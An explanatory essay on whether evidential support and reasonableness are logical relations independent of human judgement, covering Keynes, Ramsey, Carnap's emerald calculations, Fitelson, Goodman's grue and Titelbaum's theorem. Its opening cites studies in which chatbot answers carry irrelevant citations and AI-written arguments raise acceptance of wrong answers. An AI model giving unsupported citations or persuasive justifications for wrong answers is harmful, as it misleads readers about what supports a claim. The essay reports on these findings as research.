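# Whether "reasonable" can name a logical relation independent of human judgement

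## What can it mean to call a belief or an answer reasonable?

The word "reasonable" has two common uses. In one, a belief is reasonable when something really supports it, as fingerprints on a weapon support a charge of murder. In the other, a belief is reasonable when people find it sensible or acceptable. The two uses usually agree, so people rarely need to distinguish them, but philosophers dispute whether the first depends on the second. *Confirmation Theory* (Maher, 2005) recounts that John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that one claim can make another probable as a matter of logic, and that Frank Ramsey answered in 1926 that there seemed to be no such relations. The dispute now has practical relevance too, because AI systems give answers with reasons and links attached.

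Suppose someone asks a chatbot how far away the Moon is. The chatbot replies "About 384,000 kilometres" and cites a link that leads to a page about baking bread. Most readers would accept the answer without opening the page. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested answers like this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions, and each participant saw zero, one or five links with every answer. For some participants, the researchers replaced the proper links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants reported more trust in answers with links, even random ones, though random links raised trust less than proper ones. Participants looked at the address behind a link for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they did look, they trusted answers with random links no more than answers without links, although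 the people who looked may have been doubtful already.

Someone who calls the Moon answer reasonable could have the link in mind, or the reader, or the general verdict on the answer.

*Support* is the relation that holds when one claim gives some reason to believe another. The chatbot's stated ground, a page about bread, gives no reason to believe anything about the distance to the Moon, so it fails to support the conclusion whether or not any reader notices. Other evidence supports the figure very well (astronomers time laser pulses that bounce off mirrors on the lunar surface), but the chatbot did not offer it. Real failures are usually less blatant, because a page can be about the right subject and still give no reason to believe the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the links in research reports from 14 AI models. For the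 leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page confirmed the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. An AI judge did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

A belief is *reasonable from a person's standpoint* when it is sensible for that person to hold, given how matters appear to them and what they can work out. The reader of the Moon answer knows that chatbots mostly get such facts right, and has no reason to suspect the link. The reader's belief is therefore sensible. The chatbot's record also supports it, though that is a different ground from the one the answer gave. We can choose how much a standpoint includes. According to a 1994 review of his *Working Without a Net*, the philosopher Richard Foley counts a belief as rational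 when it appears, from a certain perspective, to serve the believer's goals. The perspective may be that of experts in the believer's community, so Foley accepts many notions of rationality where others look for one.

The facts a person knows may also strongly support a belief that is not sensible from her standpoint. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, discuss a juror who knows that the accused had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints cover the weapon. These facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. Then Sherlock Holmes, a known expert on trial evidence, tells the juror that they do not. Holmes is wrong this time, but she has no way to know it, and she keeps to her own assessment. Silva and Oliveira use the case to argue that evidence about one's evidence can affect whether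 a belief is justified. If they are right, the facts support guilt as strongly as before, but it is no longer sensible for her to be confident of it.

An answer is *judged reasonable* when a person or group, when asked, calls it reasonable. The trust scores in the chatbot experiment come close to such verdicts, and other experiments show how easily verdicts can differ from what the grounds support. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Some received informative explanations, some received explanations that told them nothing new, and some received none. Participants rated both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but in a later test only those who had received informative explanations earned higher bonuses than those who had received none.

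In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people exam problems that were too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an AI-written argument for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade without informing. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and with about 25 people in each group the rise for wrong answers could be chance. Still, people who saw an argument accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

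A belief that is reasonable from a person's standpoint and an answer that people judge reasonable are both *subjectively reasonable*, meaning reasonable relative to people. Truth is separate from reasonableness. The Moon answer is true, although the reason given for it is useless. People can also have good reasons for false beliefs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* suggests that many physicists of the late 1700s did.

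### The basic terms

The roll of a single die is enough to illustrate the vocabulary of the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Something that is either true or false | "The number is even" |
| Evidence | Claims that someone brings to bear on another claim | A player glimpses the die and reports "The number is above three" |
| Entailment | One claim entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false | "The number is six" entails "The number is even" |
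| Logical independence | Claims are logically independent when every combination of true and false is possible | "Even" and "above three": the numbers 4, 2, 5 and 1 supply the four combinations |
| Conditional probability | The probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true | Of the three numbers above three, two are even, so the probability of "even" given "above three" is 2/3 |
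| Prior | An assignment of probabilities to claims before the evidence in question comes in | 1/6 for each number, and so 1/2 for "even" |
| Background assumptions | Whatever one takes as given when asking whether one claim supports another | The die is fair, with faces numbered one to six |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) describes entailment as total support, and inductive logic as the attempt to extend the idea of support to grounds that fall short of entailment. Conditional probability is the usual measure of support. By this measure, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is higher than P(H), the prior probability of H. When a fair die is rolled, the evidence that the result is above three raises the probability that it is even from 1/2 to 2/3, and so supports that hypothesis. The two claims are still logically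 independent, which shows that logical independence rules out entailment but not support.

Whether evidence supports a claim can depend on background assumptions. In Maher's example, a coin lands heads on its first toss. This supports the claim that both sides are heads if we assume that the two sides are the same, but not if we assume that the coin has one head and one tail. Maher therefore says that evidence E supports hypothesis H, given background assumptions D, when P(H | E and D) > P(H | D). A statement that leaves out D is incomplete, and two people who seem to disagree about whether E supports H may only be assuming different things.

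### Some reason and enough reason

Support, as defined so far, means *some* reason to believe. A medical test shows how far that can fall short of *enough* reason. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it misses no case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all 100 test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 test positive as well. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 are correct, or just under 2%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, gives the same figure:

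P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

The positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%, so it supports the diagnosis. It does not make the diagnosis reasonable to believe, because about 49 in every 50 people with this result are healthy. It may well be a good reason to run another test.

Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues put nearly this question, which dates from a 1978 study, to 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students. Only 14 gave the right answer, and the most common answer was 95%, as Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reported in 2014. Their version left out how many real cases the test catches, but the answer stays near 2% for any test that catches most of them. Many trained people evidently found 95% reasonable, though the numbers they were given did not support it. *Boosting for insight and/or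 boosting for agency* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage with showing in 1995 that counting people, as above, makes this kind of reasoning easier.

The probability of disease after a positive result depends heavily on the prior, the probability before the test. For a patient whose symptoms already put the chance of disease at 10%, the same positive result raises it to about 69%. The diagnosis is now more likely than not, even though the test is no more accurate than before.

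Maher calls the two ideas incremental and absolute confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally when it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely when the probability given the evidence is above some threshold. Each can occur without the other. The positive test lowers the probability that the patient from the general population is healthy from 99.9% to about 98%, so it counts against a claim that remains very probable. Even specialists have confused the two. Carl Hempel, one of the founders of the subject, held that all the hypotheses a piece of evidence confirms must be consistent with one another. This is true of absolute confirmation, since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more likely than not, but it is false of incremental confirmation. If a fair coin is tossed twice and the first toss lands heads, the probabilities of "heads then heads" and "heads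 then tails" both rise from 1/4 to 1/2, even though the two cannot both be true.

An answer is *literally reasonable* when the stated evidence supports it sufficiently, whether or not anyone sees that it does. Maher assumes that the threshold for sufficient support is at least one half but doesn't specify it further, and the arithmetic doesn't determine it. A surgeon might want far more than 69% before operating on the patient with symptoms, while a doctor deciding whether to order a scan might accept less. So the degree of support could be entirely independent of human judgement even if the threshold depended on what people have at stake.

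### Independent of what?

"Independent of human judgement" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* explains independence with the example of the Moon, which is spherical whatever anyone says or thinks about it. The fact that a table is square can be independent in the same sense, even though the table is square because a carpenter made it so. The idea that support is independent of human judgement divides into at least four claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject the rest.

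The most modest claim is that support does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. *Grounding objectivity* (Thompson, 2025) discusses a minimal test of objectivity from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which is that making a judgement does not in general make it correct. Maher gives a reason to think that support passes this test. If a scientist says that the evidence makes a theory probable and a colleague objects, she cannot defend her claim by proving that she firmly believes the theory. She has to point to something in the evidence. This is a good argument about what people mean by support, but a sceptic could accept it and reply that no such relation exists. The proposal to define "follows from" by what a reader would infer denies that support is independent of judgement. Surveys of what people call reasonable cannot settle whether it is independent, because they collect people's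 judgements. Anyone who designs a test for AI answers has to decide whether readers' approval is the goal or only a rough measure of whether an answer is reasonable.

Independence from the believer's standpoint is a stronger claim. Support might vary from believer to believer without being up to them, just as a medicine can be right for one patient and wrong for another although neither has any say in it. Priors are the obvious source of variation. If people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree, then what is reasonable to believe depends on more than the evidence. The search for claims that give no reason to believe one another on *any* acceptable prior is an attempt to find something that does not vary in this way. If a belief can be reasonable for someone when nothing supports it, then at least one good sense of "reasonable" depends on the believer's standpoint.

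Every claim has to be stated in some language, which is harmless in itself, but it would be a problem if the degree of support changed when the same facts were described in a different vocabulary. For example, one person sorts balls into white and black and gives white a prior of 1/2. Another has separate words for two shades of black, counts three kinds, and gives white 1/3. This difficulty applies to attempts to make support a matter of logic, above all Rudolf Carnap's, and it also bears on whether evidence can favour one hypothesis over another without outside help.

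The boldest claim is that support would hold even if there were no human beings. This is easily confused with the claim that support is not about minds. Thompson notes that "children have minds" is an objective claim, although it could not be true in a world without minds. *Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* makes a related distinction between moral standards that hold independently of any mind and moral standards that do not have their source in any mind. The same distinction may apply to reasons to believe, which might need believers in order to exist and still not depend on what those believers think. People disagree about cases such as a footprint that dried in the mud seventy million years ago. Some would say that it already supported the claim that an animal had passed, though nobody was there to draw that conclusion. Others would say that it became a reason to believe the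 claim only once there was someone who could have believed it.

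## Can support between claims be a matter of logic?

Entailment is the best model for a relation that holds whatever anyone thinks. If support is a weaker relation of the same kind, then long before anyone existed to draw the conclusion, a footprint in the mud supported the claim that an animal had passed. Keynes and Carnap both defended this view of support, in different ways.

### Keynes's relation between propositions

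Keynes held that probability is a relation between propositions, the things that sentences state. Broad (1922), who largely agreed with Keynes's book in his review of it, explained the idea by comparing probability with implication. When p implies q, a belief in p justifies an equally strong belief in q. In many other cases, a belief in p justifies a weaker belief in q, and Keynes thought that a logical relation between p and q underlies this justification too.

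On this view, no claim is probable on its own. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, gives the example "It will probably rain tomorrow". For Keynes, this is shorthand for a relation between the claim that it will rain and the speaker's evidence, such as forecasts and falling air pressure, even though the sentence seems to be only about the weather. The relation does not depend on how things turn out. Suppose people have observed many cats, in varied circumstances, and all of them were kind to birds. This gives some support to the claim that all cats are kind to birds. If the observed cats were unusual, the conclusion may well be false, but the evidence still supported it to the same degree, just as a valid argument remains valid when one of its premises is false.

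Opinion makes no difference either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* quotes Keynes: "A proposition is not probable because we think it so." According to Peden, Keynes did not even identify probabilities with rational degrees of belief. People who want the truth should avoid believing contradictions, but "contradiction" does not mean "something people should avoid believing." Probabilities likewise guide rational people without being facts about what those people believe.

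Keynes thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that we know about them through a kind of logical intuition, by considering the evidence and the conclusion and seeing how far one supports the other. Ramsey objected in 1926 that he did not perceive these relations of support and would need an argument to be persuaded that they existed. He suspected that nobody else perceived them either, because people agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions.

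Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, notes that this argument is psychological. It weakens Keynes's account of how we know about support more than it weakens the claim that support exists, and Ramsey had earlier explained why. Keynes had written that probability must be partly relative to human powers, since nobody could know anything about logical relations that lie beyond human understanding. Ramsey (1922), in his review *Mr Keynes on Probability*, replied that this confuses the relation with our ability to perceive it. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who worries about making mistakes and therefore declares that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. But by the same reasoning, failing to perceive a relation of support does not show that there is none. In 1922 Ramsey wanted support to be more independent of human judgement than Keynes did, but by 1926 he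 doubted that any such relation existed.

Ramsey's point about disagreement is harder to dismiss. Surveyors who measure the same mountain get similar answers, and if judgements of support varied without limit, there would be little reason to think that they were all about the same thing. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, starts from the opposite observation, that scientists, juries and actuaries agree reasonably well in straightforward cases, which a logical relation would explain. But Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, suggests that shared instincts and scientific training may explain the agreement. Neither agreement nor disagreement settles whether such a relation exists, so Ramsey's request for an argument was fair.

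### Carnap's method with two emeralds

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap set out to replace intuition with calculation by defining the "degree of confirmation" that evidence gives to a hypothesis. He claimed that this degree is "entirely independent of what any person may happen to think about these sentences", and compared it in this respect with entailment. Branden Fitelson's encyclopedia article *Inductive Logic* (2005) quotes this passage and Carnap's equally important claim that statements in inductive logic, like those in deductive logic, do not depend on contingent facts. On Carnap's view, anyone who understands the evidence and the hypothesis can calculate how far one supports the other.

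A language with names for two emeralds and a single predicate, "green", is enough to show how the method works. A *state description* is a complete account, in that language, of how things might be. This language has four, because each emerald is either green or not. Carnap gave each state description a weight above zero, so that no possibility is excluded in advance, and made the weights add up to 1. The table shows two ways of assigning the weights.

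| First emerald | Second emerald | Equal weights for state descriptions | Equal weights for structure descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Green | Not green | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not green | Green | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not green | Not green | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability of a claim is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. The degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis is the conditional probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. This equals the weight of the state descriptions in which both are true, divided by the weight of those in which the evidence is true.

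Giving each state description the same weight seems the natural choice. Before anyone looks, the probability that the second emerald is green is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Now suppose that the first emerald turns out to be green. The top two rows remain, and the second emerald is green in one of them:

P(second green | first green) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2

If every possible assignment of green or not green to the emeralds gets equal weight, the next emerald has a probability of 1/2 of being green, however many green ones have been observed. Someone who reasoned this way could examine a million emeralds and learn nothing about the colour of the next. Carnap regarded this as a decisive objection to weighting the assignments equally.

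His alternative starts from *structure descriptions*, which specify how many emeralds are green but not which ones. There are three: two green, one green and none green. Each gets 1/3. The structure "one green" covers two state descriptions, which share its 1/3 and so get 1/6 each. The second emerald still starts with a probability of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, but a green first emerald now makes a difference:

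P(second green | first green) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

Once we have observed n emeralds, all of them green, the probability that the next is green is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 3/4 after two and 9/10 after eight. This is Laplace's "rule of succession". It holds because a world in which all the emeralds are green starts with a higher probability than a mixed world. The all-green world is the only one that fits its structure description, whereas several mixed worlds split the probability assigned to theirs.

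"Fails to support" now means exactly that the evidence leaves the hypothesis no more probable than before. With equal weights for state descriptions, a green first emerald fails to support the claim that the second is green, since the probability stays at 1/2. With equal weights for structure descriptions, it does support that claim. The claims about the two emeralds are logically independent in both cases, and neither calculation depends on anyone's opinion. Checking the arithmetic can settle a disagreement between two people who use the same weights, but not one that arises from using different weights. That disagreement can be about *whether* the evidence supports the hypothesis as well as how much.

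Some writers think support can also be missing because two claims are unrelated. Ramsey complained that Keynes gave every pair of propositions a probability relation, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Ramsey thought that such claims have no connection and therefore no probability relation. (A reviewer for the Mathematical Association, writing on *A Treatise on Probability* (1922), doubted that Keynes believed every pair had one.) Franklin agrees with Ramsey, and says that no number expresses how probable it is that the Moon is made of green cheese given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe. Carnap's method, by contrast, would give a number to any two claims that its language can express. If the claims were unrelated, neither would change the other's probability.

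### Which weights are the logical ones?

Carnap had a good argument for part of his answer. Deductive logic treats all individuals alike. If "c is green" entails "c or a is green", then "d is green" entails "d or a is green". Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap, explain that he required the same of inductive logic. If the evidence is that a and b are green, it must support "c is green" and "d is green" equally, because it mentions neither. This *symmetry* requirement means that the two middle rows of the table must have equal weights.

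Symmetry is enough for reasoning from a known population to one of its members. Suppose you learn that exactly nine of ten emeralds are green, but not which nine. Then any particular emerald has a 9/10 probability of being green on every symmetric weighting that gives this evidence a nonzero probability, including both of Carnap's.

Reasoning from a sample to something not yet seen is different, because both columns of the table are symmetric but they disagree. The weights 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 are also symmetric, yet under them a green first emerald lowers the probability of a green second one to 1/3. According to Leitgeb and Carus, proofs from 1971 show that symmetric weights can never make an observed instance count against the next one. That result holds only for weights that can be extended to an unlimited number of individuals, which excludes the weights above, and it still allows an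 observed instance to make no difference. Symmetry, the requirement with the best claim to be logical, therefore leaves open whether green emeralds support any conclusion about unexamined ones.

The traditional way to choose weights is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. Both columns follow this principle but apply it to different lists of alternatives, and the principle does not determine which list to use. Keynes knew that careless use leads to contradictions. If a book has a cover of unknown colour, indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but the same reasoning gives green and blue 1/2 each. He therefore restricted the principle to alternatives of the same form that cannot be divided further into alternatives of that form.

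Ramsey found a case that this restriction does not rule out. Suppose a substance has a density between 1 and 3. If equal intervals of density are equally likely, the density is as likely to be below 2 as above it. The specific volume, 1 divided by the density, must lie between 1/3 and 1. If equal intervals of specific volume are equally likely, the density is as likely to be below 1.5 as above it. Both answers can be right only if the density has no chance of lying between 1.5 and 2. Ramsey concluded that no logical relation, and so no probability, exists in such cases.

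Carnap argued in 1955 that judgements of equal probability express only that the evidence stands in the same logical relation to each alternative, and so are not factual assumptions. Fitelson objects that this assumes what it needs to explain, because we must already know how to measure support to know that the evidence favours none of the alternatives. If "favours none" means "gives each the same probability", the principle is trivially true and cannot help anyone choose between the columns.

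Weights that supposedly express ignorance also imply definite probabilities about the world. Peden calls this the Problem of the Priors. With ten emeralds and equal weights for state descriptions, the probability that at least one is green is 1023/1024, before anyone has seen an emerald or learned anything about gems. With equal weights for structure descriptions, it is 10/11. It is hard to believe that logic alone could make someone more than 99.9% sure that a green emerald exists.

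By 1952 Carnap had stopped looking for a single measure. He described a continuum of inductive methods, each with its own value of a number λ (lambda), which controls how slowly a person learns from experience. In the emerald language, if g of the n emeralds examined so far were green, then:

P(next green) = (g + λ/2) / (n + λ)

After one green emerald, the probability that the next is green is 1 if λ = 0, 2/3 if λ = 2, and 6/11 if λ = 10. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2, the value at which the observed emerald makes no difference. Carnap wrote that a scientist may change methods "just as he changes a saw or an automobile", though Leitgeb and Carus report that he later preferred to base the choice on more general principles.

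For every finite value of λ, one green emerald supports the claim that the next will be green. An infinite λ means refusing to learn from experience, which may be foolish but does not involve a contradiction. If that refusal were a *logical* mistake, one could keep a modest version of Carnap's claim, in which logic determines that there is support but not how much.

The measure that gives equal weights to structure descriptions allows learning, but it gives general laws too little probability. Suppose there are a million emeralds and the first thousand examined are all green. The next is almost certain to be green (1001/1002), but the probability that *all* of them are green is only about 1 in 1,000. If the supply is unlimited, the probability of the general law is zero, however many green emeralds have been examined. Carnap replied that what matters in practice is the next instance, and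 Jaakko Hintikka later devised systems in which laws can have a positive probability.

Carnap's measure also misses patterns. Eagle considers the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Most people would expect a 1 next, but the measure slightly favours another 0 because the sequence has five 0s and four 1s. Eagle describes a successor from computer science that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives higher prior probabilities to sequences with shorter descriptions, so it picks up the alternation. But no computer can calculate these priors in general, and for short sequences they can depend heavily on the coding scheme used for the descriptions.

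### Objective support without a unique measure

Franklin thinks critics of logical probability demand too much. In his view, logic only needs to rank some priors as better than others, not supply a single correct prior for every problem. He points out that few people infer directly from disagreement in ethics that any ethical view is as good as another, and he sees no reason to be quicker to draw that conclusion about priors.

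Franklin offers three defences. The first is that many priors carry little weight, in Keynes's sense. A coin that looks symmetrical has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and so does one that has landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws, but only the first figure will change quickly with new evidence. Disagreement about priors with little weight often stops mattering once better evidence arrives. The second is that we can often tell reasonable priors from unreasonable ones on logical grounds. The third is that many apparent disagreements about priors come from differences in background information.

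The defence based on weight fails when no better evidence is coming. Franklin himself describes a legal case in which two drivers died in a head-on collision with no witnesses, and the court had to decide whether one of them had probably been negligent. If at least one driver was negligent and nothing distinguishes them, it is as likely that only driver A was negligent as that only driver B was. Since both may have been negligent, each driver is more likely than not to have been negligent, but this verdict depends entirely on a judgement of symmetry between them.

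In Franklin's most persuasive example, all we know about a man called Tex is that he is a Texan and that 90% of Texans are rich, so the probability that he is rich is 0.9. The rules of probability alone do not require this, since Tex could be one of the other 10%, and Franklin says that people who accept only those rules have no reason to choose 0.9. Yet someone who said 0.1 would seem to be making a mistake. The example has the same form as the case of nine green emeralds out of ten, so symmetry between individuals is enough to give 0.9. It is a strong case for a logical relation of support, but it does not show that logic can justify inferences from observed emeralds to unobserved ones.

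Fitelson keeps Carnap's objectivity but gives up the search for the right weights. In *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, which grew out of a 2004 symposium, he argues that Carnap's main aims can be met without any theory of "logical probability". He proposes that support relates the evidence, the hypothesis and a *probability model*, which is a set of claims with their probabilities. He leaves the choice of model to others, but once it is specified, the degree of support is a matter of mathematics.

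Fitelson also argues that a high conditional probability is the wrong measure of support. Given that Fred Fox, a man, has been taking birth control pills, it is extremely probable that he is not pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. A good measure should be positive when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it lowers it, and it should reach its extremes when the evidence entails or refutes the hypothesis. Out of dozens of historical proposals, he finds that only one, together with variants that rank cases in the same order, meets all these conditions:

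Support = [P(E | H) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not H)]

The scale runs from −1 for refutation to +1 for entailment. With equal weights for structure descriptions, the claim that the first emerald is green supports the claim that the second is green to degree (2/3 − 1/3)/(2/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. With equal weights for state descriptions, the degree is 0. The positive result in the earlier medical example scores about 0.9, so it strongly supports a diagnosis that remains improbable.

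Fitelson compares his view with relativity. An object has a velocity only relative to a frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, its velocity is an objective matter, so "relative" need not mean "subjective". The comparison is imperfect because physicists who choose different frames still predict the same collisions, whereas people who choose different columns of the emerald table will bet differently on the second emerald. On Fitelson's account, the question "Does the first emerald support the second?" has no answer until someone supplies a model, and anyone who wants to know what to expect still has to find out which model to trust.

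In 1998 Timothy Williamson proposed an "evidential" probability, which is the probability of a hypothesis conditional on the evidence. It starts from an initial distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are in themselves, before any investigation. This distribution does not measure anyone's actual confidence, and Williamson does not assume that the form of sentences defines it. Leitgeb and Carus think the contrast he draws with Carnap on this point is a little misleading. Carnap did define one measure by form alone, in an appendix, but elsewhere he mostly stated general requirements, usually in terms of what sentences mean.

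If Williamson is right, the emerald question can have a correct answer even though no formal rule picks it out. Similarly, there is a fact about whether Ann is taller than Ben, even though we can't learn it from the form of the sentence "Ann is taller than Ben". But we can measure heights, and Leitgeb and Carus note that Williamson says little about the initial probabilities. Someone who rejects his view can repeat Ramsey's request for an argument that these probabilities exist, and can also ask how we could discover what they are.

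Recent surveys mostly judge Carnap's original programme a failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it "falls apart", because many inductive methods remain and nothing shows that any one of them is uniquely rational. Eagle calls the prospects for a purely formal account of support "fairly dim", and Fitelson reports a consensus that the project is unpromising even by Carnap's own standards. Leitgeb and Carus are more sympathetic. They argue that every reasonable method of induction relies on presuppositions and fails when these are false, and they credit Carnap with making such presuppositions explicit. Peden examines several philosophers who adopted Keynes's idea but disagreed with him about the priors, and finds that none clearly improved on Keynes's treatment of the problem.

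These verdicts count against the attempt to derive a single measure of support from logic, but they do not make support a matter of opinion. Eagle shares the pessimism about Carnap and accepts that people may reasonably start from different priors. He still denies that support is subjective, because for given priors, how far the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis is an objective fact.

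## Does evidence favour one hypothesis without help from outside it?

Carnap used "green" as the basic word for describing the two emeralds in his calculations. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on that choice. Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, mentions an early example of Goodman's, from 1946, about marbles drawn from an urn. Suppose that all the marbles drawn by VE day were red. Each also fits the stranger description "either drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". Both descriptions are true of the whole sample, but they lead to opposite predictions about the next marble.

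Goodman's best-known version uses the invented word "grue". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (Norton, 2006) defines a thing as grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t has not arrived, also grue. If these emeralds give us reason to believe that all emeralds are green, they seem to give us just as much reason to believe that all emeralds are grue, and so that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

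Goodman rejected the obvious objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue for things examined before t and green for everything else. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which would mean grue for things examined before t and bleen for everything else. Norton points out that the two sets of definitions are the same sentences with the words exchanged, so no formal feature of "green" can set it apart.

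In terms of probability, both hypotheses entail the evidence E, that every emerald examined so far is green. It follows from Bayes' rule that

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

The evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", since it rules out rivals such as "all emeralds are red". But it raises the probability of both hypotheses in the same proportion, so whichever was more probable beforehand remains so. Evidence *favours* one hypothesis over another when it gives more reason to believe the first, which for Carnap means that the first is more probable given the evidence. In Goodman's case, the evidence therefore favours one hypothesis only if that hypothesis had the higher prior probability.

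### Two emeralds in three languages

The same thing happens in Carnap's language for two emeralds. Suppose "grue" applies to the first emerald if it is green and to the second if it is not. A language whose only predicate is "grue" can describe the same four possibilities as a language whose only predicate is "green". So can a language with a single name for the pair and two predicates, "begins with a green one" and "matches", where a pair matches if both emeralds are green or neither is.

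The table assigns equal weights to structure descriptions in all three languages. The pair language has only one name, so no two of its state descriptions share a structure, and each gets a weight of 1/4.

| Basic predicates | Both green | Only the first green | Only the second green | Neither green | Probability that the second is green, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
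| "Grue" | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| "Begins with a green one", "matches" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

So the same observation supports the claim that the second emerald is green, counts against it or makes no difference, depending on which predicates are basic. Carnap's symmetry requirement also allows the weights in the "grue" row. In the pair language, the requirement rules nothing out, because there are no two individuals to exchange.

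Carnap could accept all three rows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated degrees of confirmation as relative to a linguistic framework, and statements about them as true or false because of that framework's rules. This removes the contradiction but leaves open which colour to expect.

### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proved that no measure of how evidence favours hypotheses gives the same answer in every language. His proof does not assume that favouring has anything to do with probability. It applies to any relation that holds when evidence e favours hypothesis h1 over hypothesis h2, and shows that no such relation can meet three conditions together.

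The relation is *antisymmetric* if e never favours both h1 over h2 and h2 over h1. It is *substantive* if it holds in at least one case where e, h1 and h2 are logically independent. Most everyday cases must be of this kind, since our evidence seldom entails or refutes the hypotheses we care about. The relation *treats predicate permutations identically* if consistently swapping predicates preserves it. If e favours h1 over h2 and we swap "F" and "G" throughout all three sentences, the new e must favour the new h1 over the new h2. This must hold in every language that can express everything relevant to the case and whose basic sentences are logically independent.

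Two emeralds are enough to show how the conditions clash. We can describe a pair with the predicates "ends with a green one" and "mismatched", meaning that one emerald is green and the other isn't. All four combinations are possible, and each settles whether each emerald is green. The first emerald is green either when the second is green and the two match, or when the second isn't green and the two are mismatched. So in this language, the evidence that the first emerald is green becomes "exactly one of the two predicates applies". Exchanging the predicates leaves this evidence unchanged but turns the hypothesis "the second emerald is green" into "the emeralds are mismatched", and vice versa. If the evidence favoured either hypothesis over the other, it would therefore also have to favour the other over it. Antisymmetry forbids this, so the evidence can favour neither. Yet once we know that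 the first emerald is green, "the emeralds are mismatched" is true exactly when the second is not green.

Those three claims can't all be true, so they are not fully independent. But Titelbaum proves that a language with the same effect exists whenever the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent. In his example, a number is drawn at random from 1 to 10. The evidence that it lies between 1 and 5 seems to favour "odd", which fits three of the five remaining numbers, over "between 4 and 7", which fits two.

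To make these hypotheses swap places, we need to pair up the possibilities. The number 9 fits only "odd" and 6 fits only "between 4 and 7", so we can swap them. Both 1 and 3 fit the evidence and "odd" but not the other hypothesis. Their partners must fit the evidence and "between 4 and 7" but not be odd, and only 4 does. The proof makes up for such shortages by introducing an unrelated property. If someone tosses a fair coin during the draw, 4 divides into "4 with heads" and "4 with tails", which we can swap with 1 and 3. The numbers 2, 5 and 7 stay where they are. We then need predicates whose exchange produces these swaps. Four are enough if we also divide 8 and 10, which fit neither the evidence nor either hypothesis.

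If the draw was fair, 1 is twice as likely as "4 with heads". But adding "the draw was fair" to the evidence only eliminates more possibilities, and we can then build a new language for the larger body of evidence. A rule that we should match our confidence to known chances would break the tie, but it gives statements about chance a special role and so doesn't treat all predicates alike.

The theorem covers only evidence and hypotheses that we can state in a finite language without words such as "all" and "some". Titelbaum thinks this limit matters little, because the proof needs only one simple case of favouring between independent claims to get started. He explains the result by saying that evidence eliminates some ways the world might be but does not rank those that are left. If some of these are more probable than others, they were already ranked that way before we had the evidence.

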